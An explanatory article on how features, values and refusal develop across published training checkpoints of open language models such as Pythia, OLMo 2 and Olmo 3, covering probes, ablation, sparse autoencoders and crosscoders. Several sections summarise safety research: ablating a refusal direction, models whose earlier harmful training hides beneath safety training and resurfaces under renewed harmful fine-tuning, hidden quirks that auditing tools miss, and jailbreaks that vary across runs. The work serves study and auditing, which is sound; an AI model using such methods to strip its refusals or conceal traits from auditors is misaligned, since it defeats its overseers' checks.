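# How features, values and refusal emerge across the training checkpoints of language models

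## What is a training checkpoint, and which models have published theirs?

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of a language model's weights at one point in its training. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model computes, and most current models have billions of them. At each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Developers save copies along the way, at least so that they can restart a crashed run from the latest one. When a developer publishes these copies as a series, called a checkpoint suite, anyone can load the model as it was after one percent or half of its training and run the same test on each version.

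Researchers use such comparisons to study when a model begins to encode a concept such as harm, when it starts to refuse dangerous requests, and which part of its training sets the values its answers express. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that interpretability research, the study of what a model computes internally, mostly treats a trained model as static, and that public checkpoint suites have made it possible to study the training process systematically. Some of this work tries to explain how a mechanism forms, changes or disappears. Other work uses the changes over time to investigate the finished model, for example to decide between rival explanations of one of its mechanisms.

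### The stages of training in one model

Olmo 3 7B Instruct is a chat model with 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit laboratory. It is a good example because Ai2 published the data, code and checkpoints for its whole training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes that process.

The first stage is pretraining, which uses over 90 percent of the computing. The model reads 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and learns to predict each token from those before it. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. About 76 percent of the tokens come from web pages and 14 percent from academic PDFs, and the rest are code, mathematics and a little Wikipedia. Ai2 kept constructed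 question-and-answer sets and chat examples out of this stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the last pretraining checkpoint as step 1,413,814, which works out to about 4.2 million tokens a step.

Midtraining keeps the same objective but changes the data. Its 100 billion tokens are roughly 20 percent code, 19 percent synthetic mathematics, 14 percent synthetic questions and answers, 8 percent "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning from other models) and 6 percent instructions with answers. Selected web pages and PDFs make up about a third. Some of the instructions come from *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier Ai2 recipe for turning base models into assistants. A base model of this kind has therefore trained on a good deal of assistant-style text before assistant training begins, so a researcher who finds assistant-like behaviour in it cannot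 assume that the behaviour came from ordinary web text.

Ai2 stripped the chat formatting from these examples. In a test that left the special markers in, the model began to print them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, largely because the scoring program could no longer find the answers.

Training on a further 50 billion tokens of long documents, mixed with midtraining data, then extends the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. This long-context extension completes the base model, Olmo 3 Base.

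Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The loss is still next-token prediction, but developers usually compute it only on the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. The Instruct model's examples give direct answers without a thinking trace and include calls to outside software functions.

Ai2 began Instruct SFT from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, a sister model trained on examples with long thinking traces, rather than from the base model. The released models look like a simpler chain, which *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists as base, Instruct SFT, DPO, Instruct. Comparing the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore measures the effect of two rounds of fine-tuning on two datasets.

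Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes next. Each example holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For either answer y, let r(y) be the logarithm of the probability that the model now gives it minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave at the start of the stage. In its standard form, DPO minimises

−log σ(β · [r(preferred) − r(rejected)]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that sets the scale. Only the gap between the two terms counts, so the loss can fall even while both answers become less likely. For the Instruct model Ai2 included conversations of several turns and adjusted the lengths of the answers to encourage brevity.

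The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. This works well for math problems with known answers and code that must pass a test. Ai2 uses the term somewhat more broadly, since the training prompts for Olmo 3 Think also include general chat, where no program can determine whether an answer is right.

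### Activations, directions and probes

Researchers can compare the insides of checkpoints by measuring activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer of a model produces for each token. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 7B, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A single number seldom has a clear meaning. Researchers usually model a feature, a property of the input that the model encodes, as a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

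A made-up model with two numbers per activation is enough to show the standard methods. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 5) and (4, 7), and two harmless prompts produce (0, 3) and (2, 1). The harmful mean is (4, 6) and the harmless mean is (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives the difference-in-means direction, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, u = (0.6, 0.8).

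The score of any activation along u is its dot product with u. For (4, 7) that is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.0. The other harmful prompt scores 6.4, and the harmless ones score 2.4 and 2.0. The point midway between the two means scores 4.7, and the rule "harmful if the score exceeds 4.7" classifies all four prompts correctly. This rule is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Many studies instead fit the probe by logistic regression, which optimizes the direction to separate the two classes and may give a direction other than u.

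Ablation removes the direction from an activation. Subtracting 8.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) from (4, 7) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), whose score along u is zero. If the model refused the prompt before the ablation and answers it afterwards, the refusal depended on that direction. Steering adds the direction instead. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless activation (0, 3) gives (3, 7), whose score of 7.4 is well inside the harmful range. The researcher then checks whether the model starts to refuse a harmless request.

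Ablation and steering test what causes a model's behavior, which a probe cannot do because it can succeed on information that the model never uses. A probe can also succeed by picking up an unrelated difference between the prompts. If every harmful prompt in the sample were about chemistry and every harmless one about cooking, u would capture the difference in subject as well as the difference in harm.

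The date at which a model learned something depends on whether a study measures the model's activations or its output. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to the step-1,000 checkpoint of Pythia-1B, a small open model. The model scored "is" above the correct "are". When they converted the same final activation into word scores with the finished model's output layer, "are" scored higher. The early output layer had not yet learned to express the distinction. He and colleagues therefore call information "available" once a linear probe can decode it from the activation, and "natively expressed" once the model's own output favours the right answer.

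They also checked whether their probes' success came from the model's training, as a careful probe study must. They ran the probes on the untrained model, on the bare words of the prompt and on random numbers, since success on any of these would mean that training explained little of the result. With shuffled labels, the probes scored below 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Researchers must name a property in advance to use probes or difference-in-means directions, but not to use sparse autoencoders or crosscoders, which learn a list of features from the activations.

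### The published suites

Four releases from two organisations supply much of the material for research of this kind.

| Suite | Sizes | Pretraining checkpoints | Tokens per step | Data public? | Post-training stages public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70M to 12B | 154 per model: step 0; steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512; then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 | 2.1 million | Yes, with the exact order | None exist |
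| PolyPythias (2025) | 14M to 410M | About 7,000 in 45 new runs, on Pythia's schedule | 2.1 million | Yes, with the order for each seed | None exist |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Thousands across the family; for the 7B model, from step 150 | 4.2 million (7B); 8.4 million (13B, 32B) | Yes | SFT, DPO, final model |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B, 32B | Step 0, then from step 1,000 | 4.2 million (7B); about 8 million (32B) | Yes | SFT, DPO, final model |

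EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia for scientific comparison and accepted some loss of performance. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and trained all eight again on a version without near-duplicates. Every model in a set was trained on the same data in the same order, so a difference between two sizes at the same step cannot come from differences in training data.

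Each Pythia training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so multiplying a step number by about 2.1 million gives the tokens processed so far. Step 512 falls at 1.1 billion tokens, step 1,000 at 2.1 billion (0.7 percent of the way through the run), step 10,000 at 21 billion, and the last step, 143,000, at 300 billion.

Because the data order is known, researchers can also run experiments. Biderman and colleagues started from earlier checkpoints and retrained the last 7 percent and the last 21 percent of the run on text with most of the gendered pronouns made feminine. This lowered the models' gender bias on a targeted test. Rerunning training with altered data can show what produced a behaviour, while checkpoints alone show only when it appeared.

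Pythia has one run for each size and dataset, so a sudden change at some step could be typical of training or specific to that run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for the small models by adding nine runs at each of five sizes, with different random seeds for the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. With the originals, that makes fifty runs. Training mostly followed the same course across seeds, but two of the 410M runs had sudden spikes in loss and ended up as outliers in accuracy. Someone with only one of those two runs could not have known that it was unusual. Nothing comparable exists for the larger Pythia models, because the cost of the runs limited the project to 410M and below.

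The Pythia models are also weak by current standards, and EleutherAI never trained them as assistants. Van der Wal and colleagues found that their small models did no better than guessing on several of the harder benchmarks, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) excluded every Pythia model below 410M for poor performance. Studying refusal and expressed values requires models that have gone through post-training, and Ai2's releases are the main resource for this. The first, *OLMo* (2024), came with more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps.

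OLMo 2 added larger models, and for each size Ai2 released a checkpoint from the end of each post-training stage. The 1B model has an extra checkpoint from partway through reinforcement learning, and the 7B Instruct model has six, from step 60 to step 360. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a separate Ai2 repository that covers the early training of the 1B model. Ai2 did the same for Olmo 3, which uses newer data and adds the Think models and RL-Zero, a set of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

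The Olmo releases have gaps that matter for dating changes during training. He et al. did not use Olmo 3 because it has no pretraining checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000. The 7B model trains on 4.2 million tokens a step, so this gap covers its first 4.2 billion tokens. Pythia has eleven checkpoints in the same span, not counting the untrained model.

Step numbers also restart at each training stage, and the number of tokens per step can change between stages. Olmo 3 7B's midtraining checkpoints run to about step 47,600 for 100 billion tokens, which implies about 2.1 million tokens per step, half the pretraining figure.

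A final base model may not be a checkpoint from any single training run. Walsh and colleagues ran the midtraining of OLMo 2 7B three times on differently ordered data and averaged the three sets of weights to produce the final base model. For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged four runs.

Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining require some caution in any suite. Ettinger and colleagues point out that a model's measured quality partway through depends heavily on the learning rate, the size of the adjustment at each step. Developers lower it towards the end, and performance improves as they do. A raw checkpoint can therefore do worse on a test than the same model would have done if developers had lowered the learning rate at that point. To judge the 32B model during its run, Ettinger and colleagues averaged four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart.

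Most other open series have more widely spaced checkpoints. In the comparison by He and colleagues, SmolLM3 has a checkpoint only every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens, and TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens. Amber, from the LLM360 project, has 360 checkpoints, numbered by their order in the series rather than by training step. More models are available for comparing one post-training stage with the next. *Tulu 3* provides SFT, DPO and final models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, although Meta has not published the pretraining data. *Coopshift* (2026) assembled a base, an SFT and a further-trained model from each of seven families, including SmolLM2, Zephyr and InternLM2.

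Comparing models saved at the ends of training stages shows what changed during a stage, but not when. Because Ai2 published the SFT data and code, outside groups have rerun Olmo 3's recipe and saved the weights step by step, which shows whether a change came early or late in the stage. A rerun shows how a model trained this way develops, but it is evidence about the original model only to the extent that the two end up behaving alike.

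No large new suite seems to have replaced these in 2026. Every alternative suite that He and colleagues list dates from 2025 or earlier. They add four 31M-parameter models, each trained on 10 billion tokens to test one point about the output layer. Fully open models with 70 billion parameters include Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2, both of which Ettinger and colleagues compare with Olmo 3.

The developers of closed frontier models do not publish checkpoint series. OpenAI does not release weights for its main GPT models, and Anthropic does not release them for Claude. Many "open-weight" developers release only the final model; Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no public base model. Outsiders' knowledge of how refusal and values develop during training therefore comes from smaller open models, and they cannot directly check whether it also holds for the leading commercial systems.

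## Why can a finished model not show when a behaviour arose?

Different courses of training can produce models that behave alike. When they do, researchers cannot tell from a finished model's behaviour when that behaviour appeared, whether it was once stronger or weaker, or which stage of training produced it.

Three hypothetical models each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests. The table shows how many each would have refused at earlier points in its training.

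| Model | Halfway through pretraining | Base model | After SFT | After DPO (finished) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 98 | 90 |

Model A's pretraining text contained many transcripts of chatbots declining requests, and the model learned to continue such text with refusals. SFT added almost nothing. Model B's pretraining text contained few such transcripts, and the model learned to refuse from the example answers in SFT. Model C was trained on stricter SFT examples and then lost some of its refusals during DPO.

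These differences matter when someone wants to change the models. Suppose all three refuse too many harmless medical questions, and the developer repeats SFT from the base model with fewer refusals among the examples. B and C would probably change a lot, and A much less. Another round of the same DPO might lower C's refusals further, but the developer couldn't tell that from its score of 90. Safety-related values rose and then fell in Olmo 3, so real models can take a path like C's.

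Examining the finished models' activations would not settle the matter either. Finding a refusal direction in all three would help explain how each model refuses now, but not when the direction formed. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott compares the study of models to biology and psychology, where researchers study development because it yields insights that the mature organism may not. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* warns that when explanations ignore a model's development, it is hard to tell the useful ones from those that merely make a pleasing story.

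### DANGERLENS: matched refusals, different histories

The argument depends on whether different training histories end in the same behaviour. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, tested this by building pairs of models whose histories they controlled. They used Qwen1.5, an open-weight family from 2024, at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 prompts with safe answers. They first trained a second copy on harmful answers to the same prompts, then gave it the same safety training. They repeated the procedure three times at each size.

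The two copies then behaved almost identically on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful compliance. For every size and history, they complied with between 0 and 0.42 percent of requests on average, or at most one or two of the 320.

Yang and colleagues looked for internal differences with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in the middle of the model would affect the output and so turns it into a ranking of words. They took the top 20 words at four points in each answer, for 800 prompts covering eight types of harm, and averaged over layers between 45 and 90 percent of the way through the model. They then had another language model count the words that named a concrete harmful goal or means relevant to the request, without telling it which copy had produced them.

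The copies with earlier harmful training had higher average counts at all three model sizes. The gap was about 0.07 words per list of twenty at 0.5B, 0.11 at 4B and 0.07 at 7B, or one extra word in every nine to fifteen lists.

These small gaps need cautious interpretation because three runs per size give little evidence of how much they vary between runs. The difference was also reversed in three of the 24 combinations of model size and harm type (violence at 0.5B, and cyber abuse and identity-targeted abuse at 7B). Yang and colleagues report 95 percent intervals that exclude zero for the Jacobian lens at every size, such as 0.05 to 0.20 at 4B. But those intervals come from one training run per size, so they reflect how much the result depends on the choice of prompts and don't measure how much it would change if training were repeated.

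The size of the gap also depended on the lens used to measure it. With a simpler lens that skips the Jacobian step, the gap disappeared at 0.5B and fell to 0.05 at 4B and 0.04 at 7B. When both copies shared one lens fitted to the original model, it grew to 0.14 at 0.5B, 0.30 at 4B and 0.24 at 7B. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size, at least for the two larger models.

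The histories also affected behaviour when training resumed. Yang and colleagues gave both copies the same 200 harmful examples. At 4B, the copy with the harmful past then complied with 45 percent of the HarmBench requests, and the other copy with 33 percent. The gap had closed by 800 examples. At 7B, the gap after 200 examples was only 4 points, smaller than the standard deviation of 7 or 8 points between runs of the same kind of copy.

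*DANGERLENS* supports the premise that models with equal refusal scores can have different histories. It also counts against the stronger claim that a finished model carries no trace of its past. Yang and colleagues could see the trace because they had a twin with a known history to compare against. An auditor with only one of the two models would get a word count but could not tell whether it was high or low for a model of that kind.

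A difference in pretraining can stay hidden in the same way. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared two versions of a 1B OLMo 2 model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining text. After SFT they refused about equally often, but the same DPO training then lowered refusal by 32.2 points in one and 24.0 in the other.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to show harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They trained each quirk in seven different ways, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

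Szablewski and colleagues then tried to discover the quirks with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It led to the right quirk in 41 percent of attempts on average, but in only 11 percent when the quirk had been added through altered examples in the normal DPO data. Of the seven ways they added quirks, this is the closest to how a model would pick up an unplanned trait, so tools that work on deliberately altered models may do worse on ordinary ones. The tools worked best when they could compare the altered model with a reference model.

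### Is a base model enough, or can the data answer the question?

A researcher who has both the base model and the finished one can learn much more. In the invented example, the base scores of 88 and 4 distinguish model A from model B, but they don't distinguish B from C, because both go from 4 to 90. Comparing two endpoints shows only the net effect of all the training between them. It also doesn't show when a behaviour arose during the base model's own training. If Olmo 3 Base refused a request, a researcher would need a checkpoint from before midtraining to help show whether the instruction examples in midtraining were responsible.

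Another objection is that researchers can trace a finished model's behaviour back to the training data behind it, a method called data attribution. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for OLMo 2 7B, which refused a certain type of harmful request after SFT but sometimes answered it after DPO. For each such request, they ran the responses from before and after DPO through the SFT checkpoint and subtracted the average activation for the earlier response from that for the later one. This gave a direction for the change in behaviour. They computed a similar direction for each of the 378,341 preference pairs, from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the direction for the change in behaviour.

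Removing the top-ranked pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful answers by 63 percent. This is stronger evidence about cause than a series of checkpoints could give by itself. But the method required the SFT checkpoint, the DPO checkpoint, the full preference data and a new training run for each test. The result therefore supports open training records and does not show that a finished model is enough.

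The influence of one training example on another also changes as the model learns, and can switch between helping and hurting. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) demonstrates this in a toy model and in language models. Attribution at the last checkpoint may therefore misstate what an example did earlier in training.

The question of what a piece of data contributed to a model can also be ambiguous. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that some methods estimate what the data would contribute if developers shuffled the dataset and trained again, while others estimate what it contributed to this particular model, given the order of training. The answers can differ because later data tends to have more influence, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two questions.

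### The date of a change is not its cause

Comparing two neighbouring checkpoints can show that a change happened between them, but not what caused it. Between SFT and DPO, the data, the loss and usually the optimizer's settings all change at once. If refusals fall during DPO, any of these could be responsible. Finding out which requires another run in which only one of them differs. Xiao and Aranguri kept the DPO procedure and changed the preference pairs, so their result is evidence about the effect of the data.

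Trott and a co-author studied how Pythia models come to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The ability appeared at around step 1,000. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, certain attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) began to attend to the word that settles the meaning at about the same time. This timing suggested that the heads helped produce the ability, and an experiment then tested that idea.

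This suggested that the ability depended on the heads, but two things can change together without one depending on the other. Trott and his co-author therefore disabled the heads at every checkpoint. Performance fell by more than when they disabled random heads, and only at checkpoints where the ability already existed. Disabling the heads removed only part of the ability, particularly in the larger models, where several heads seemed to perform the same function. The experiment shows that the ability depends partly on these heads, but finding out what in the training text caused them to form would require rerunning the training with altered text.

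Knowing when a behaviour arose can still be useful before anyone knows why. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work in which checkpoints from partway through a run were better than smaller finished models at predicting what the finished model would memorise. A developer who saw a model starting to memorise private information could change the remaining training data without fully understanding why it was happening.

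### One run may not stand for others

A date taken from one series of checkpoints describes only that training run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that different attempts to get around safeguards succeed on models that had the same training data and safety training but came from separate pretraining runs.

Training runs can differ more at some checkpoints than at others. Trott reports that Fehlauer and colleagues (2025) compared the word predictions of PolyPythias models that differ only in their random seed. The predictions quickly became more alike early in training, then grew apart, and later slowly came together again, although this last phase was weaker in the smaller models. Trott found much the same in his own work on when models prefer "I gave him the ball" to "I gave the ball to him". Runs that end close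 together may therefore have been further apart in the middle of training, which the finished models would not show. A mid-training checkpoint from a single run can also be a poor guide to other runs, even where the final checkpoint is a good one.

Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over seeds treats the details of each run as noise. That makes sense for a general claim about how models learn to refuse. But someone responsible for one deployed model needs the details of that model's own run, and an average over runs with different seeds could mislead them.

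### Who can examine a model from before its safety training?

Researchers want base models and early checkpoints partly as a reference, for the reasons Szablewski and colleagues found, and partly to learn what a model could do before it was trained to refuse. A finished model that refuses a dangerous question might lack the knowledge, or might have it and still refuse. A version from before safety training helps to show which.

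Outsiders can do this work themselves when a model is fully open. Ai2 (2026) describes how the interpretability company Goodfire investigated Olmo 3's preference training, which had made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to examples in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected answer did not. It also found shifts that nobody had thought to test for, including a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Ai2 has an interest in advertising its own openness, but Goodfire did rely on the individual preference pairs, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipe, none of which can be recovered from the final weights.

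With a closed model, only the developer and people it gives access to can run such tests. The developer has the early snapshots and can also train a version that follows instructions but has never learned to refuse. Outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to report.

Releasing such versions freely is risky because a model that follows instructions without refusing will help with a dangerous request as far as its knowledge allows. A research model with a billion parameters may not know enough to help much. But if an equivalent version of a frontier model were stolen or leaked, whoever obtained it would have the frontier model's full capabilities without the public version's safeguards.

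Releasing earlier checkpoints adds less risk where a developer has already published the finished weights. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, even the 7B copy with no earlier harmful training went from almost no compliance to 43 percent after 200 harmful examples, so withholding the earlier checkpoints of such a model would give little protection. They still restrict access to their models' full harmful answers, and they recommend access controls, logging and institutional review for anyone working with such checkpoints.

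## How can one feature be followed from checkpoint to checkpoint?

To find out when a feature emerged, researchers have to recognise it in earlier checkpoints. This is difficult because training keeps changing the directions a model uses to encode features. A direction that separates plural from singular nouns in the finished model may have no clear meaning at step 500. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Pythia-160M, the direction of most features after about step 1,000 was almost perpendicular to their direction before it.

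Researchers can follow a property named in advance, such as harm, by estimating a new direction for it at each checkpoint. Most use some form of sparse autoencoder to follow features that nobody has named.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, its dictionary, which it learns from many activations. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 numbers each, and Ge and colleagues trained dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features for this model. A dictionary can be longer than the activation because models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, in directions that overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition.

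The SAE first computes how strongly each feature is present, then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = g(E a + b)

â = D f + d

Here a is the activation, f is the list of feature strengths and â is the reconstruction. The function g sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive values too. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts E, b, D and d to minimise the squared distance between a and â plus a penalty on the feature strengths. The penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero.

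Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly by using the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, or by using the third alone with strength 5. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the third direction alone, with a total of 5 rather than 7. Over millions of tokens, this penalty leads the SAE to give frequent patterns their own directions. Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

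The order of features in an SAE's dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 might respond to plural nouns at one checkpoint and to French text at the next. Renumbering the features would solve only part of the problem, because SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different features, as He and colleagues note.

### Matching separate dictionaries

One solution is to train a separate SAE on each model and look for pairs of features that are active on the same tokens. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, did this with four one-layer models. They trained the first on English and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories. They made the fourth by interpolating between the weights of the two fine-tuned copies. Each SAE had about 16,000 features.

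Horn and Elliott recorded the strength of every feature over 3 million tokens. They called a feature of the earlier model "persisting" if its strengths correlated above 80 percent with those of some feature in the later model, and "disappearing" otherwise. They called a feature of the later model "emerging" if it had no match in the earlier one. Only 959 of the base model's features persisted into either fine-tuned copy.

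In an invented example, a feature has strengths of 0, 3, 0, 5, 0 over five tokens, and a feature in the next model's dictionary has strengths of 0, 6, 0, 10, 0. Correlation ignores scale, so the correlation is 1 and the feature counts as persisting. If the closest match were instead 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, the correlation would be 0.34. The original feature would then count as having disappeared, although a narrower version of it still responds to one of the same two tokens.

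Similarly, a feature for Python's exception handling correlated at only 41 percent with its closest match in the Lua model, which also responded to the word "except" but was more active on other tokens. The four models' versions of a feature for assigning values to variables correlated more strongly, at 85 percent on average.

Horn and Elliott chose the 80 percent threshold by inspecting pairs by hand. A missing match could mean that the model lost the feature, that the feature changed, or that the second SAE divided the activations differently. The SAEs also learned from different text, because each was trained on its own model's training data. Training two SAEs on the same model and counting the features that fail to match would give an estimate of how many mismatches come from the SAEs themselves. A count of disappearing features is weak evidence of a change in the model unless it exceeds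 that number.

### Applying the final dictionary to earlier checkpoints

Researchers can avoid matching features between checkpoints by training one SAE on the final checkpoint and applying it to the earlier ones. Feature 12 then has the same number and direction throughout. He and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on the output layer of Pythia-160M, also called the unembedding. This layer holds a row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the last activation. They trained their SAEs on these rows, so their features describe weights rather than activations.

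The final checkpoint's SAE reconstructed the final output layer well but failed on early checkpoints, probably because its dictionary covers only directions that matter at the end of training. He and colleagues found that the output layer's structure changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, roughly the first one percent of the run. In another of their dictionaries, which covered 32 checkpoints of the same model, about 43 percent of the features were strong early and weak late. An SAE trained only on the final weights is unlikely to learn such features.

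If a feature scores near zero at step 256, the model may lack it, or may encode it in a direction that the final dictionary doesn't contain. Using the final dictionary is probably safer for comparing late checkpoints, because Ge and colleagues found that directions in Pythia-160M's activations rotated only gradually after step 1,000 and still resembled their early form at the end of training.

### Crosscoders

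A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that trains on several checkpoints at once and gives them a single list of features. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024, originally to follow features across the layers of one model. Ge and colleagues adapted it to pretraining checkpoints, as did Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*. For a token x and checkpoints c, it computes

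f(x) = g( Σ_c E_c a_c(x) + b )

â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + d_c

and training minimises

Σ_c |a_c(x) − â_c(x)|² + λ Σ_c Σ_i Ω( f_i(x) · |D_c,i| ).

The first line is the encoder, which takes the token's activations from all the checkpoints and produces one strength f_i for each feature i. The second line is the decoder, and each checkpoint has its own. The vector D_c,i is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, so a feature's direction can change during training while its index i stays the same.

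The loss is the reconstruction error, summed over checkpoints, plus a sparsity penalty whose weight λ the researcher chooses. In the penalty, Bayazit and colleagues use a function Ω that leaves its input unchanged. Ge and colleagues use one that levels off, so a very strong contribution is penalized little more than a moderate one.

The length |D_c,i|, called the decoder norm, indicates how strong the feature is at checkpoint c. Suppose a feature for plural nouns forms at step 5,000. The encoder gives it a high strength on the word "teachers", and every decoder receives this same strength, including the one for step 0. Any contribution from the feature at step 0 would worsen the reconstruction and add to the penalty, so training shrinks its decoder norm there almost to zero. The penalty multiplies strength by norm because training could otherwise keep the penalty low by making every strength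 tiny and every norm huge.

The table gives invented norms for one feature at five checkpoints. On a token where the feature has strength 4, its contribution to the reconstructed activation has a length of 4 times the norm.

| | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 70,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Length of contribution at strength 4 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 3.60 | 4.80 | 2.40 |
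| Norm as a share of its maximum | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints where its norm exceeds 0.3. They need a threshold above zero because their design leaves small norms on inactive features. This feature has a lifetime of three checkpoints and first appears at step 10,000. With a threshold of 0.25, its lifetime would be four checkpoints and it would first appear at step 1,000.

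The absolute size of a norm is partly arbitrary. Halving all five norms and doubling the feature's strengths would leave every reconstruction and the penalty unchanged, but the norms would be 0.025, 0.14, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.30, and the lifetime would fall to two. He and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each feature's norms by their maximum, as in the table's last row, and interpreting only the shape of the curve.

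A feature's measured lifetime also depends on which checkpoints the researchers include. Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, and 20 of those come before step 10,000. A feature that formed at step 14,000 and lasted to the end would have a lifetime of 12 checkpoints out of 32, although the model had it for 90 percent of training.

To check that norms measure strength, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes at every checkpoint to predict from the activation whether a given feature was active. The larger the norm, the smaller the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87. This supports comparing a feature's norms across checkpoints, but it does not show that the model uses the feature, because the probes' labels came from the crosscoder itself.

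In tests by Ge and colleagues, a single crosscoder trained on many checkpoints reconstructed each one about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, with similar sparsity. A crosscoder that He and colleagues trained on the output layers of 32 Pythia-160M checkpoints was much sparser than separate SAEs. It used between 1.9 and 3.5 percent of its features for each row, while the SAEs used 11 to 14 percent and reconstructed the rows only slightly better.

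Memory and training time grow with the number of checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a model with a billion parameters takes six hours on one large graphics processor for two checkpoints and twelve hours for three. The version by He and colleagues takes less computing to prepare because it needs only the saved weights, not text. It also covers the whole vocabulary, including words that a sample of text might miss, but it shows only how the output layer develops.

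### Does the model use the feature?

A high decoder norm means that a feature helps to reconstruct the activations, but the model may not use that feature in a given task. To find out whether it does, researchers estimate how much the model's answer depends on the feature.

Ge and colleagues tested sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. The attribution score of feature i is

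attr_i(x) = f_i(x) · ∂m/∂f_i,

the feature's strength times the rate at which m changes with that strength. It estimates how much m would fall if the researchers removed the feature. When a matched sentence with the opposite answer exists, such as "The teacher near the desk", they replace f_i(x) with the difference between the feature's strengths on the two sentences. With invented strengths of 4 on the plural sentence and 0.5 on the singular one, and a rate of 0.3, the score is 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05. Using the difference excludes the effect of anything that both sentences share.

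The rate may change as the feature weakens, so Ge and colleagues average it over ten points between the two strengths, a technique called integrated gradients. They checked the estimates by ablation, and found that removing a few dozen of the highest-scoring features was enough to disrupt each task they tried. Keeping only those features usually restored performance, but not on a task where the model had to work out which of two named people had received something. The score can evidently miss features that a harder task also needs.

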